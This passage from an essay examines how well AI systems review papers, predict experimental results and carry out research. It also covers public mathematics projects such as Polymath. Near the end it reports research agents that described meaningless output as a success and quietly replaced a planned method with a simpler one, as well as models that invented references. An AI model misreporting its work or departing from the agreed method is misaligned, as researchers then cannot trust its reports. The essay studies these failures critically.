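The rest of the reward covered the form of the review and its quality as judged by another language model. On 1,000 new ICLR papers, the trained model had the highest average rating of the systems tested, and human evaluators preferred its reviews on three of four qualities. But when Fang and colleagues tested it on papers with planted logical errors, it found only 27 per cent of the errors, compared with 21 per cent for the best competitor.

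General-purpose models can also write reviews that sound plausible without judging papers as human reviewers do. Alharbi had two older open models review 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. They gave every group of papers, including clear rejections, an average score between 7.0 and 8.1. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received. One of the models then acted as editor and agreed with the conference's decisions on 60.6 per cent of the review pairs, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Because the models' scores were so high, that rule must have accepted nearly every paper.

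Newer models seem to do better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that reviews by systems built on recent models track human judgements of quality well. But two committees often disagree, so even a perfect match with one committee's decisions would not mean that the model was right.

### Finding planted errors

Planted errors give a clearer test because the investigator knows the right answer. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. A model trained to reproduce those reviews would learn to overlook the flaw, so imitating reviewers may not be enough.

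Alharbi's two models found 12 per cent of 145 planted errors, or 22 per cent when told to check the paper's claims against its results. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 errors that undermine a paper's main claims, GPT-5 located 39 per cent when allowed ten guesses. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Their best system, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6 per cent, and six models together found 83.3 per cent. The benchmarks use different errors, so not all of the increase reflects better models.

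*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports similar results from a test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details from one paper, along with the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system's review raised the possibility of unreported measures, although these were common in the TESS psychology studies. A model that misses such gaps in a paper is also unlikely to infer much about the work behind it.

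Finding many errors is less impressive if a system objects to everything. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many were justified. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms using unaltered copies of astrophysics and machine learning papers. Most of the twelve systems tested had a false alarm rate below 10 per cent.

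Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues built a review system on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and it detected more than 70 per cent of the contradictions they had planted in papers' main claims. When they gave it papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, it raised a similar concern in 26 per cent of cases and identified the exact problem in 16 per cent. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, which may explain part of the drop.

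### Reviews written with language models

Language models wrote part or all of many recent reviews. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. For ICLR 2026, Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated that models had written about 21 per cent of reviews entirely. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this figure and notes that it comes from an industry report that was not peer reviewed.

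The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at ICML 2026, in which Kim and colleagues compared two policies on reviewers' use of language models. One policy banned their use. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's software classed 52 per cent as human-written for papers under the ban and 37 per cent for papers under the looser policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a way it did not allow.

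None of these figures shows how much of the judgement came from a machine. Detectors often classify a review as machine-written when a person wrote it and a model only polished it, and polishing was the most common use in the survey. A reviewer can also ask a model for criticisms and rewrite them by hand, which a detector would probably miss.

The effect of machine writing on scores is also uncertain. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) summarises research on ICLR 2024 which found that reviews written with a model's help significantly influenced scores and acceptance rates. In the ICML trial, papers under the two policies had average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and similar acceptance rates. But many reviewers ignored the policies. In the randomised groups, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only 13 to 22 percentage points, so the trial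 would have shown less than a quarter of any effect machine writing has on scores.

Machine-written reviews are a problem for training a model on human judgement, because the model would partly learn the opinions of earlier models, presented as those of experts. Agreement between reviewers also becomes weaker evidence, because two people who consulted the same model may both repeat its mistakes. ICLR reviews from before 2024 largely avoid this problem, but their number is fixed and the research they discuss is getting older.

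In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman suggests that conferences run approved software to check proofs, calculations and code, and that reviewers use their own judgement to decide whether a paper is new and important. She was writing about the reviews for ICLR 2027. The AI-text detector Pangram scored about half the reviews of her own submissions above 50 per cent, though this is one author's experience.

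ICLR had asked reviewers who used a model to also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with it. Unlike a finished review, those documents would show what the reviewer thought before getting help and what changed afterwards. Hullman doubts that reviewers comply with such requests.

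## Mathematics worked out in public

Participants in a few mathematics projects worked together on public blogs, so outsiders can read the work itself as well as reviews written after it was finished. These projects should come closer than any others to a complete record, because everything the participants told each other in the blog comments is text.

### The first Polymath project

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem in public. He meant a problem that doesn't split naturally into many small tasks, according to a passage quoted by Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

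Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, specifically its version for strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing every x in a template such as 1x3x with 1, then with 2, then with 3 gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. These three strings form a combinatorial line, which resembles a winning row in a many-dimensional game of noughts and crosses. According to the theorem, any fixed share of all strings of length n, however small, must include a whole line if n is large enough. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof from another branch of the subject, but it gave no estimate of how large n has to be, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I* explains. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, or a good reason to think that his approach to one wouldn't work.

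Gowers's rules asked for short comments with one idea each, and welcomed incomplete thoughts. *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions as we go along* (Barany, 2010) quotes a rule against writing anything that required going away to calculate on paper. Gowers wanted everyone to show their thinking instead of working in private and reporting back.

The group began discussing the problem on 1 February, and on 10 March Gowers announced that they had essentially solved it. By late March the project had produced more than 1,000 mathematical comments and about 59 pages on a shared wiki, and 23 people had made notable contributions. The formal write-up took closer to six months, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in a later project. Gowers thought the comments might be "the first fully documented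 account of how a serious research problem was solved".

### An approach that failed

Gowers started the discussion with an approach that he had neither gotten to work nor found fatally flawed, according to Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration*. The approach relied on a resemblance to an easier theorem about "corners" in a square grid, which are sets of three points of the form (x, y), (x + d, y) and (x, y + d).

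A string of 1s, 2s and 3s can be described by two sets, the positions U of its 1s and the positions V of its 2s. If D is the set of positions that change along a line, the three strings on the line are (U, V), (U ∪ D, V) and (U, V ∪ D), where ∪ means combining two sets. These three strings look just like a corner. The corners theorem follows from the triangle removal lemma, by which all the triangles in a network with relatively few of them can be removed by deleting relatively few links. It was therefore natural to try the lemma here too.

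The lemma is useful only for networks that contain a substantial share of all possible links. In Gowers's network, U and V can be linked only if they have no position in common. For strings of length n, only (3/4)^n of all pairs of sets meet this condition, or about one pair in three trillion when n is 100. The group gave the approach its own discussion thread and looked for a version of the lemma that would work in such a sparse network.

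The proof they eventually found uses a different strategy. If a set of strings contains no line, it must be denser than average on some smaller copy of the same structure. Repeating this step would eventually push the density above 100 per cent, which is impossible. A reader can check the whole proof without encountering the triangle removal lemma, but the thread records the resemblance that made the first approach attractive, why it was hard to carry out, and how experts tried to rescue it.

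### Gaps between primes

Polymath8, which began in 2013, has a longer record. Yitang Zhang had just proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70 million. Readers soon noticed that small changes to his argument lowered this number, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped organise their efforts into a project.

| Stage | Proven limit on the gap |
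|---|---|
| Zhang's paper, May 2013 | 70,000,000 |
| Early changes by individual readers | 59,470,640 |
| Polymath8, end of June | below 7,000 |
| Polymath8, end of first phase | 4,680 |
| James Maynard, working separately | 600 |
| Polymath8 with Maynard, second phase | 246 |

The work divided into five parts, and an improvement in one part fed into the next. At its peak the discussion received about 50 comments a day.

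The blog also records how long the group persisted when stuck, including the attempts that fell short, which a paper could leave out. Maynard had lowered the limit to 12 by assuming an unproven conjecture. To improve on that, the group needed a measure of its method's efficiency to exceed 2. Successive refinements raised the measure to 1.845, 1.937 and 1.951. After several weeks the group found a trick that raised it to 2.018, which lowered the limit to 8, though only under a stronger conjecture.

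Some of the mistakes are just as visible. Gergely Harcos, one of the participants, posted several proofs of an inequality before he found out the inequality was false. He did not regret leaving them online because, he wrote, "We try and we often fail."

Projects that never reached their goal are public too. Polymath7 stalled, but another mathematician used some of its ideas in a separate paper. These public records are important because archives rarely preserve scientists' notebooks from such failures, though the number of public projects is small.

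### What people wrote in the comments

In smaller experiments called Mini-Polymaths, Tao invited people to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In the third, held in 2011, 27 people took 74 minutes to solve the problem. Ursula Martin and Alison Pease classified its 174 comments by main activity in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013). Examples made up 33 per cent, conjectures 20 per cent, steps towards a proof 14 per cent and new concepts 10 per cent. The other 23 per cent were mostly clarifications, references to other comments and friendly remarks.

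The problem concerned a line that rotates around one of several points until it touches another, then rotates around that one. Participants had to show that, with the right start, the line would keep returning to every point. The process was called a "windmill", and several people imagined a single sail extending in one direction from the pivot. With three points in a triangle and a fourth in the middle, such a sail leaves the middle point and then moves from corner to corner forever. The claim therefore seemed false until somebody explained that the line extends in both directions. Someone writing up a solution would have no reason to mention this misunderstanding.

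The percentages are less reliable than they look. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) reclassifies the same discussion and finds a nearly equal split, with examples at only about 20 per cent. It also counts 147 comments, not 174. Both analyses still put most of the discussion outside the proof itself.

In *The polymath project* (2011), Cranshaw and Kittur report that a small share of the participants in the first Polymath wrote most of the text, but that almost everyone contributed something influential. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares the research projects with the Olympiad ones and finds that fewer people dominated the research discussions.

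They also tested whether a program could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. It did clearly better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, though the task was hard for both. A comment's own wording was more useful than the surrounding comments. Readers can therefore recognise some important steps without seeing how others responded.

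The question-and-answer site MathOverflow contains a much larger amount of informal mathematics. By 2013 it had 23,000 users and 40,000 conversations. In a sample that Martin and Pease examined, 90 per cent of questions received at least a partial answer, and people acknowledged and corrected errors in 37 per cent of the discussions. But most questions were about existing theories, and Martin and Pease saw little of the invention of concepts that they had found in the Mini-Polymath.

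### What the blogs missed

The rule against private calculation was only a guideline. In the first project, Gowers wrote "Got it!" and promised the details after his lecture. His comment records when he had the idea but not how. Polymath8 participant Pace Nielsen woke up one morning and realised that a construction the group was attempting would contradict a known barrier. Tao built a lattice from his son's construction toys to picture ways of cutting up a cube. The blog contains the conclusions people drew from such work, and sometimes a description of the work.

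Some of the most important contributions to Polymath8 were nearly complete when they reached the project. Four specialists worked out a better way to handle one part of Zhang's argument before sharing it. Maynard deliberately avoided the project's first phase and found his method while revisiting his own earlier ideas. His method made much of that phase's work unnecessary for the original goal, but the thinking behind it isn't on the blog.

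Participants also knew they had an audience, and several found it uncomfortable to make permanent, public mistakes. Colleagues told Pace Nielsen they were impressed by his bravery. Maynard said he had been more willing to share half-formed ideas because he had not realised how many people were reading. Any ideas that people kept to themselves are missing from the record.

Barany argues that the blog format also affected the mathematics. It favoured ideas that people could explain in a comment, while other approaches risked failing because nobody else could follow them. Numerical limits suited the format particularly well because participants could collect them in tables. Barany also notes that some posts were later edited or removed.

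Only a few people did this kind of work regularly. *Polymath* (2009), a blog post from the time, quotes a remark that the contributors had settled down to a handful, and Polymath8 had perhaps a dozen or two. The comments are an excellent record of what this small group of confident mathematicians chose to type, but writing replaces the drawing and gesturing that Thurston valued in conversation.

### A small amount of text

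These records are also tiny compared with the mathematical literature. If a Polymath comment averages 100 words and a paper 8,000, the first project's 1,000 comments contain as many words as about 12 papers. In 2013 the main preprint archive held about 750,000 papers in mathematics and related fields, or 6 billion words at that length. If a MathOverflow conversation averages 500 words, the site's 40,000 conversations come to 20 million words, about 0.3 per cent of the archive's total. The assumed lengths are guesses and all these collections have grown, but finished papers would still contain far more words if the guesses were wrong by a factor of ten.

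Newer projects produce a different kind of record. In September 2024 Tao started the Equational Theories Project to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million questions in all. Contributors discussed them in a public chat, shared code on GitHub and wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Software did most of the routine work, and by April 2025 they had answered all the original questions.

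Lean checked the proofs, so people could accept a stranger's contribution without trusting its author. But a Lean proof, like an ordinary one, contains only the steps that worked. The chat and the project's history contain the failed attempts and the reasons for trying the successful steps.

### What AI systems have proved

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued in *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025) that language models lack examples of mathematicians at work. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year but had contributed only modestly to new theorems. He pointed out that the internet has plenty of material on solving competition problems, while research papers contain little more than theorems and proofs. He had sometimes spent weeks on a theorem and written up only the last day's work.

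Fortnow imagined equipping every mathematician with a camera and transcribing everything, including the ideas that fail. He doubted this would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen in people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain them. He suggested that AI might have to learn as doctoral students do, from endless failure. One reader replied that Tao had called for a database of failed attempts, and another pointed to videos Gowers recorded of himself solving problems.

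Polymath and MathOverflow show that some examples exist, but they are small, which supports Fortnow's complaint. His description of AI's contribution became outdated faster. Much of the early evidence on that contribution comes from a public website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a discussion page for each. Another test, First Proof, began in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers secret for a week.

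| Claim | Result | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten Erdős problems (October 2025) | It had found solutions already in the literature | Bloom objected, and the OpenAI executive who had made the claim withdrew it |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system, solved Erdős problem 728 (January 2026) | A proof of the problem as participants interpreted it | Lean checked the proof, but people had to judge the interpretation |
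| A Google system settled 13 Erdős problems listed as open (January 2026) | Five solutions seemed new, and eight were already in the literature | Mathematicians checked the answers |
| An OpenAI model solved six First Proof questions (February 2026) | OpenAI later withdrew one answer | Experts judged the other five likely to be correct |
| A Google system solved six First Proof questions (February 2026) | Most experts consulted accepted all six | The experts disagreed about one answer |

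The Google team tried its system on 700 Erdős problems and concluded that the ones it settled had probably stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were hard. The successes in the table are still real mathematics, and they understate what AI can now do because by October 2026 newer models had replaced the ones that produced them. They do not show that text alone was enough, because the developers also used reinforcement learning.

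Part of the checking took place in public discussion on Bloom's site, where people found earlier solutions and pointed out when a system had answered an easier question than the one Erdős meant. Lean cannot catch either problem, because it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given.

Access to the literature can also have drawbacks. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes working with models that could not search the web and sometimes invented references. Participants still had the impression that proofs were more likely to be correct without web access. Gilbert compares this to advising students to stay out of the library for a couple of weeks and try a problem themselves.

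## Experiments on what language models learn about research

When a model finds a proof, researchers cannot tell from the proof whether the model learned how to do so from its training text or from practice. They have therefore also tested narrower abilities, such as predicting the result of an experiment or naming the earlier work a discovery depended on.

### Choosing between two abstracts

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested 15 language models on BrainBench, a benchmark built from 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. For each abstract, an expert wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions. Models and human experts had to pick the original.

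Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models did not have to answer in words. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss per token. In the paper's illustration, the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, which correspond to losses of 0.38 and 0.78 nats.

The models averaged 81.4 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for the 171 experts. The human average rose to 66.2 per cent when counting only answers from experts who rated their knowledge of the topic most highly.

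Models such as Llama 2 and Falcon are several generations old, but the result is still useful because some of them had only been pretrained. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, and it beat the experts too, so learning to predict finished papers was enough to do well at this task.

It is less certain which information the models used. Authors already know the result when they write the opening of an abstract, so the background may hint at it. Marta's introduction, for example, proposes that heat protects yeast, and a reader would naturally favour the version in which it does. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, which suggests that they used the rest of the abstract and did not simply notice awkward editing. But this test removed both the background and the methods, so it can't show whether the models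 predicted the result from the methods or used a hint in the background.

### Predicting results without seeing them

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions written by experts about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported after March 2025. About 40 per cent of the questions are multiple choice, 32 per cent require an explanation of the expected result, and 28 per cent require a number, which must fall within a range the experts considered reasonable. The models could not search the web.

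| Test | What the model has to do | Models | Experts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Choose between two abstracts | 81.4% on average | 63.4% | 50% |
| SciPredict | Choose an option, describe a result or give a number | 14–26% | About 20% | About 10–13% |

The last figure for SciPredict assumes three or four options per multiple-choice question and no lucky guesses on the others.

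Guessing accounts for much of the contrast between the two tests. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of BrainBench's questions and guesses the rest. Their accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

For the experts, k is 27 per cent, not far from their score of 20 per cent on SciPredict. For the models, k is 63 per cent, so their scores fall much more than the experts' on the harder test.

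The models' scores drop partly because they have to produce an answer instead of recognising one. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions without changing anything else, nearly all the models did worse. Even with background information, Gemini 3 Pro got about 42 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right but only about 13 per cent of the numerical ones. A numerical result such as Marta's 62 per cent survival also depends partly on noise, whereas BrainBench usually requires only the direction of an effect.

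The two tests also cover different fields and use different models, so format may not explain the whole gap. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares formats more directly by asking the same models yes-or-no, four-choice, date and free-response questions.

The human score on SciPredict may be a little low. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched experts to questions in their own specialities, but they list zoology among the backgrounds of people who answered questions on particle physics. The models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also no longer the leading ones.

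Free-response questions can also overstate a model's ability if the grading is lenient. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) gave models the topic and research question of 45 recent papers on materials and asked what each study had found. GPT-5 then split the real and predicted findings into separate claims and scored their agreement. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 out of 1 when given no description of the experiment.

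A prediction that a treatment strengthens a material can receive credit here even if the details are wrong. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted the main relationships correctly but added an optimum dose that the paper did not report. Predicting success will also usually be correct when most papers report it. GPT-5 wrote the research questions after reading the full papers, so their wording may hint at the results.

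### Knowing which predictions to trust

A poor predictor can still be useful if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues therefore asked models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they rated least feasible to predict and about 80 per cent on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave.

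Yet the models did better on questions that the experts considered predictable. The difference in difficulty affected the models' answers, but their ratings didn't reflect it.

On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts, and warn that asking a model to state its confidence may be less reliable. The models in SciPredict might have looked better by the same measure, but Sehwag and colleagues used the models' own stated confidence ratings, partly because companies often do not give outsiders access to their models' probabilities.

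The models also had trouble deciding which facts were relevant. Background information chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models improved even when given facts they had already answered questions about correctly. When they wrote their own background notes first, most did worse than with no notes. They seem to have learned many of the necessary facts from text without learning which ones an experimenter would consider.

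### Training on failed reactions

None of these tests changes what a model learns from, so they cannot show whether records of failure would help. Chemists have come closer to testing this. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues collected almost 4,000 attempts to grow crystals from laboratory notebooks at Haverford College in Pennsylvania. Many had failed, and nobody had published them. The team described each attempt by its temperature, acidity, quantities and ingredients, and trained a program to predict whether crystals would form.

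They then used the program to select conditions for making new vanadium selenites, a family of crystalline compounds, from ingredients they had not tried before. The conditions it selected worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those chosen by experienced chemists. Bisht and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models need knowledge of failures.

The program was a classifier, not a language model, and a classifier needs examples of both outcomes to learn the boundary between them. The comparison with chemists shows that the notebooks were valuable, but the notebooks also contained successes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the value came from the failures.

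In a 2019 follow-up, Xiwen Jia and colleagues ran 548 reactions under randomly chosen conditions. A program trained on a small set of random reactions did better than one trained on a larger set that chemists had chosen. Even a record of every failure would leave out the conditions chemists never chose to try.

In 2025, Alessandra Toniato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model on both successful and failed reactions. In one controlled dataset, the model performed well with as few as 20 successful reactions when it also had at least 40 times as many failed ones. This suggests that data on failed reactions is most useful when there are few successful ones to learn from.

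A failed reaction is easy to record as a list of conditions and an outcome, but learning when to give up on an idea is harder. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models working in simulated laboratories could extend known results but did not notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to the lack of failures in the training text. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing two models that differ only in whether their training text included records of failures.

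### Writing in the missing thoughts

Where no record exists, a model can try to invent one. Ruan and colleagues tested this on mathematical web pages with TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters:

1. They split each page into chunks of a few sentences.
2. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read each chunk and the text before it, and wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to the chunk.
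3. They placed this invented thought either before or after the chunk, at random. With the thought first, TinyLlama learned to use it to predict the text. With the thought second, it learned to infer thoughts from text.
4. TinyLlama trained on the result in the usual way, by predicting the next token.

TinyLlama solved 5.7 per cent of the competition problems in the MATH dataset after repeated training on the original pages, and 25.4 per cent after training on pages with the added thoughts. It solved 11.2 per cent when trained on a much larger supply of new pages with the same total computation.

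Some of this gain must have come from GPT-4o-mini, which was better at mathematics than TinyLlama. To check this, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the pages with detailed reasoning in the text. That raised the score to 19.4 per cent, so keeping the thoughts separate added another six points.

They then had TinyLlama write its own thoughts after a short start on ones from GPT-4o-mini. For each chunk x, it wrote four possible thoughts z, and a program chose one at random with probabilities proportional to the weight

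w = p(z, x) / q(z|x)

The ratio used to choose thoughts has a high numerator when a thought is plausible in itself and makes the text easy to predict. The denominator is the model's probability of writing that thought after seeing the text, and dividing by it corrects for thoughts the model produces too readily. TinyLlama trained on the chosen thoughts and then wrote new ones, and its score improved over at least three rounds of this process.

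The text therefore contained more to learn than ordinary training had extracted. But the weights favour likely explanations, so they would not help the method find an unlikely one, such as Marta's broken incubator.

### Research histories built backwards

*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) uses a similar approach to create whole research histories. Each of the dataset's 1,170 histories starts with a broad question and leads through searching and reading to a research idea, and 688 of them continue to a full proposal.

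Every history starts from a real paper or proposal, but the model that writes it, called the Generator, doesn't have access to this target. It searches the literature available at a chosen date, takes notes, compares ideas and rejects some of them. A second model, the Advisor, has access to the target and checks each step. It sends a step back if the Generator uses a term from the final paper too early, cites a paper it has not yet found or invents evidence.

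Guo designed this arrangement to avoid what the paper calls the hindsight problem. Many different histories could lead to the same proposal, and a model that already knows the proposal tends to write a history that leads directly to it. Hiding the target proposal from the Generator makes its early steps less direct and more believable.

The histories are still likely to be too tidy. Quality control rejects or repairs any history that drifts from the intended problem or its central mechanism. Marta's project would have failed this check because she began with sugar and ended with heat. Guo does keep some histories that end with a slightly different idea, and describes the sequence of stages as a design convention, not a claim about how all scientists work. But the histories stop before any experiment, so a surprising result cannot change the plan. The commit histories in ResearchTrails contain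 less explanation, but they include real changes of direction.

### Naming what a result required

*SCIPATHS* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work backwards from a result to the contributions that made it possible. Five machine-learning researchers took results that later papers had built on, such as a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions about images, and listed the components each result needed to exist in its claimed form. The benchmark contains 262 of these lists.

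Given only a short description of the result, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.189. It listed about five components per result, and on average fewer than one matched the researchers' list.

The grading was strict, since a prediction had to express the same requirement as an item on the list. The researchers' own lists of components for eight trial papers matched in only about 74 per cent of cases. However, when Gemini 3.1 Pro could read the paper and evidence of how others had used it, its lists scored roughly 0.60 under similarly strict grading. Much of the low score therefore comes from what the models could not work out without the paper.

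Giving GPT-5.4 each paper's related-work section raised its score only from 0.152 to 0.212. This is surprising because the papers appeared between 2023 and 2025, so the models were probably trained on some of them. Pretraining on a paper does not seem to ensure that a model can reconstruct what the work depended on.

A model could score perfectly without recovering the research process, because the lists contain what a result logically needed rather than what the researchers tried. For Marta's paper, a list might include a reliable way to count surviving cells, but it would omit the sugar trials and the incubator.

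### Agents that do the research

Other experiments have agents carry out a whole research project. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a paper with as little human help as possible. The attempts used six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers.

Three attempts failed. The fourth tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, by checking whether the model's answers varied in meaning. The method did not work, so the system switched to investigating why. It found that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, so the method wrongly classifies the prompt as harmless. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as the main author, accepted the resulting paper as a borderline case, one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions.

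This system changed direction after a failure, which is at least a small counterexample to the claim that models trained on successes cannot learn to do so. People still chose the idea, gave some guidance during the work and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper.

The agents kept returning to outdated software, apparently because it was common in their training text. When a program took too long, one agent replaced the planned method with a much simpler one. Agents also forgot earlier decisions and described meaningless output as a success. In one attempt, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though the standard method it was using for comparison performed 95 per cent below its established level.

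Trehan and Chopra call for more records of failed attempts, including explanations of why obvious approaches fail. Such records might have helped an agent recognise the faulty comparison, but they would do little to improve its memory. Trehan and Chopra themselves suspect that the false reports of success come from training that rewards models for being agreeable.

Their models date from 2025. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that writing and running the programs was no longer the main difficulty. AI systems have had clearer successes with mathematical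 proofs, which are easier to check.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, gives another reason why agents might struggle with long projects. Scientists keep forming hunches as they run experiments, including many they can't put into words. A language model largely stops learning in this way when its training ends. During a long project, it has to pass notes to later sessions, like a series of temporary workers who each spend a week in a job and leave a written handover for the next.

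If Lee is right, agents' written records also leave out part of the research process, because a hunch that an agent can't write down disappears at the next handover. He acknowledges that agents can read and write notes far faster than people, which may make up for some of the loss. More complete records of human research would not solve this problem, because what is lost is knowledge the agent gained during its own project.

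### Separating text from trial and error

These trials are poor evidence on whether human text contains enough of the research process, because developers also train current agents' models with reinforcement learning. An agent that repairs a failed experiment may have learned how from its own failures during that training, even if no researcher ever described a similar failure.

Failures are equally hard to interpret, because a model may learn something from text and then lose part of it, or become less able to show it, in later training. Bisht and colleagues argue that training on human preferences narrows the range of hypotheses a model proposes. On BrainBench, versions of models tuned for conversation or instructions scored about 3 percentage points lower than the versions that had only been pretrained.

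BrainBench and TinyLlama largely avoid the first problem, but they concern predicting results and solving set problems, not running a project. The ResearchTrails comparison did vary the text by giving a model guidance from either histories or final papers, but that model had already completed its later training.

A better experiment would vary the training text and the reinforcement learning separately, using four models of the same size. Two would train on finished papers, and two on the same amount of text from a mixture of papers and process records such as notebooks, commit histories and meeting transcripts. One model from each pair would then go through identical reinforcement learning. All four would also get the same few examples of tool use, because a model straight from pretraining does not normally act as an agent.

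The models would then choose and carry out experiments on questions that nobody had answered when the training text was written. Experts who did not know which model had done the work would judge the results. With invented figures, the share of successful projects might look like this:

| Training text | Pretraining only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10% | 40% |
| Papers and process records | 25% | 42% |

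In this example, the process records add 15 percentage points before reinforcement learning but only 2 afterwards. The model clearly learns something about research from the records, but it could have learned most of this from its own attempts. A developer who tested only the finished agents would see almost no benefit from the records. If the figures in the last column were 15 and 45 per cent, the records would be providing something that papers alone do not and that reinforcement learning can build on.

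Researchers could train a fifth model on the same process records in shuffled order, and a sixth on invented histories like those in IdeaTrail. If the sixth did as well as the models trained on real records, there would be little reason to collect notebooks and transcripts.

The experiment would be difficult to run. Small models might fail every project, which would hide any difference between them. Large models would be expensive and would need more process records than anyone has collected. Results from programming projects also might not apply to research on yeast.

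Text free of the effects of reinforcement learning is also getting harder to find. Recent web pages, peer reviews and code include a lot of writing by models trained with reinforcement learning. A new model can learn from this writing in pretraining, so even if it has never attempted a task itself, it may have learned indirectly from other models' attempts. Training only on text from before late 2022 mostly avoids this problem, but it excludes transcripts of researchers working with coding agents, which are among the most detailed records of the research process.
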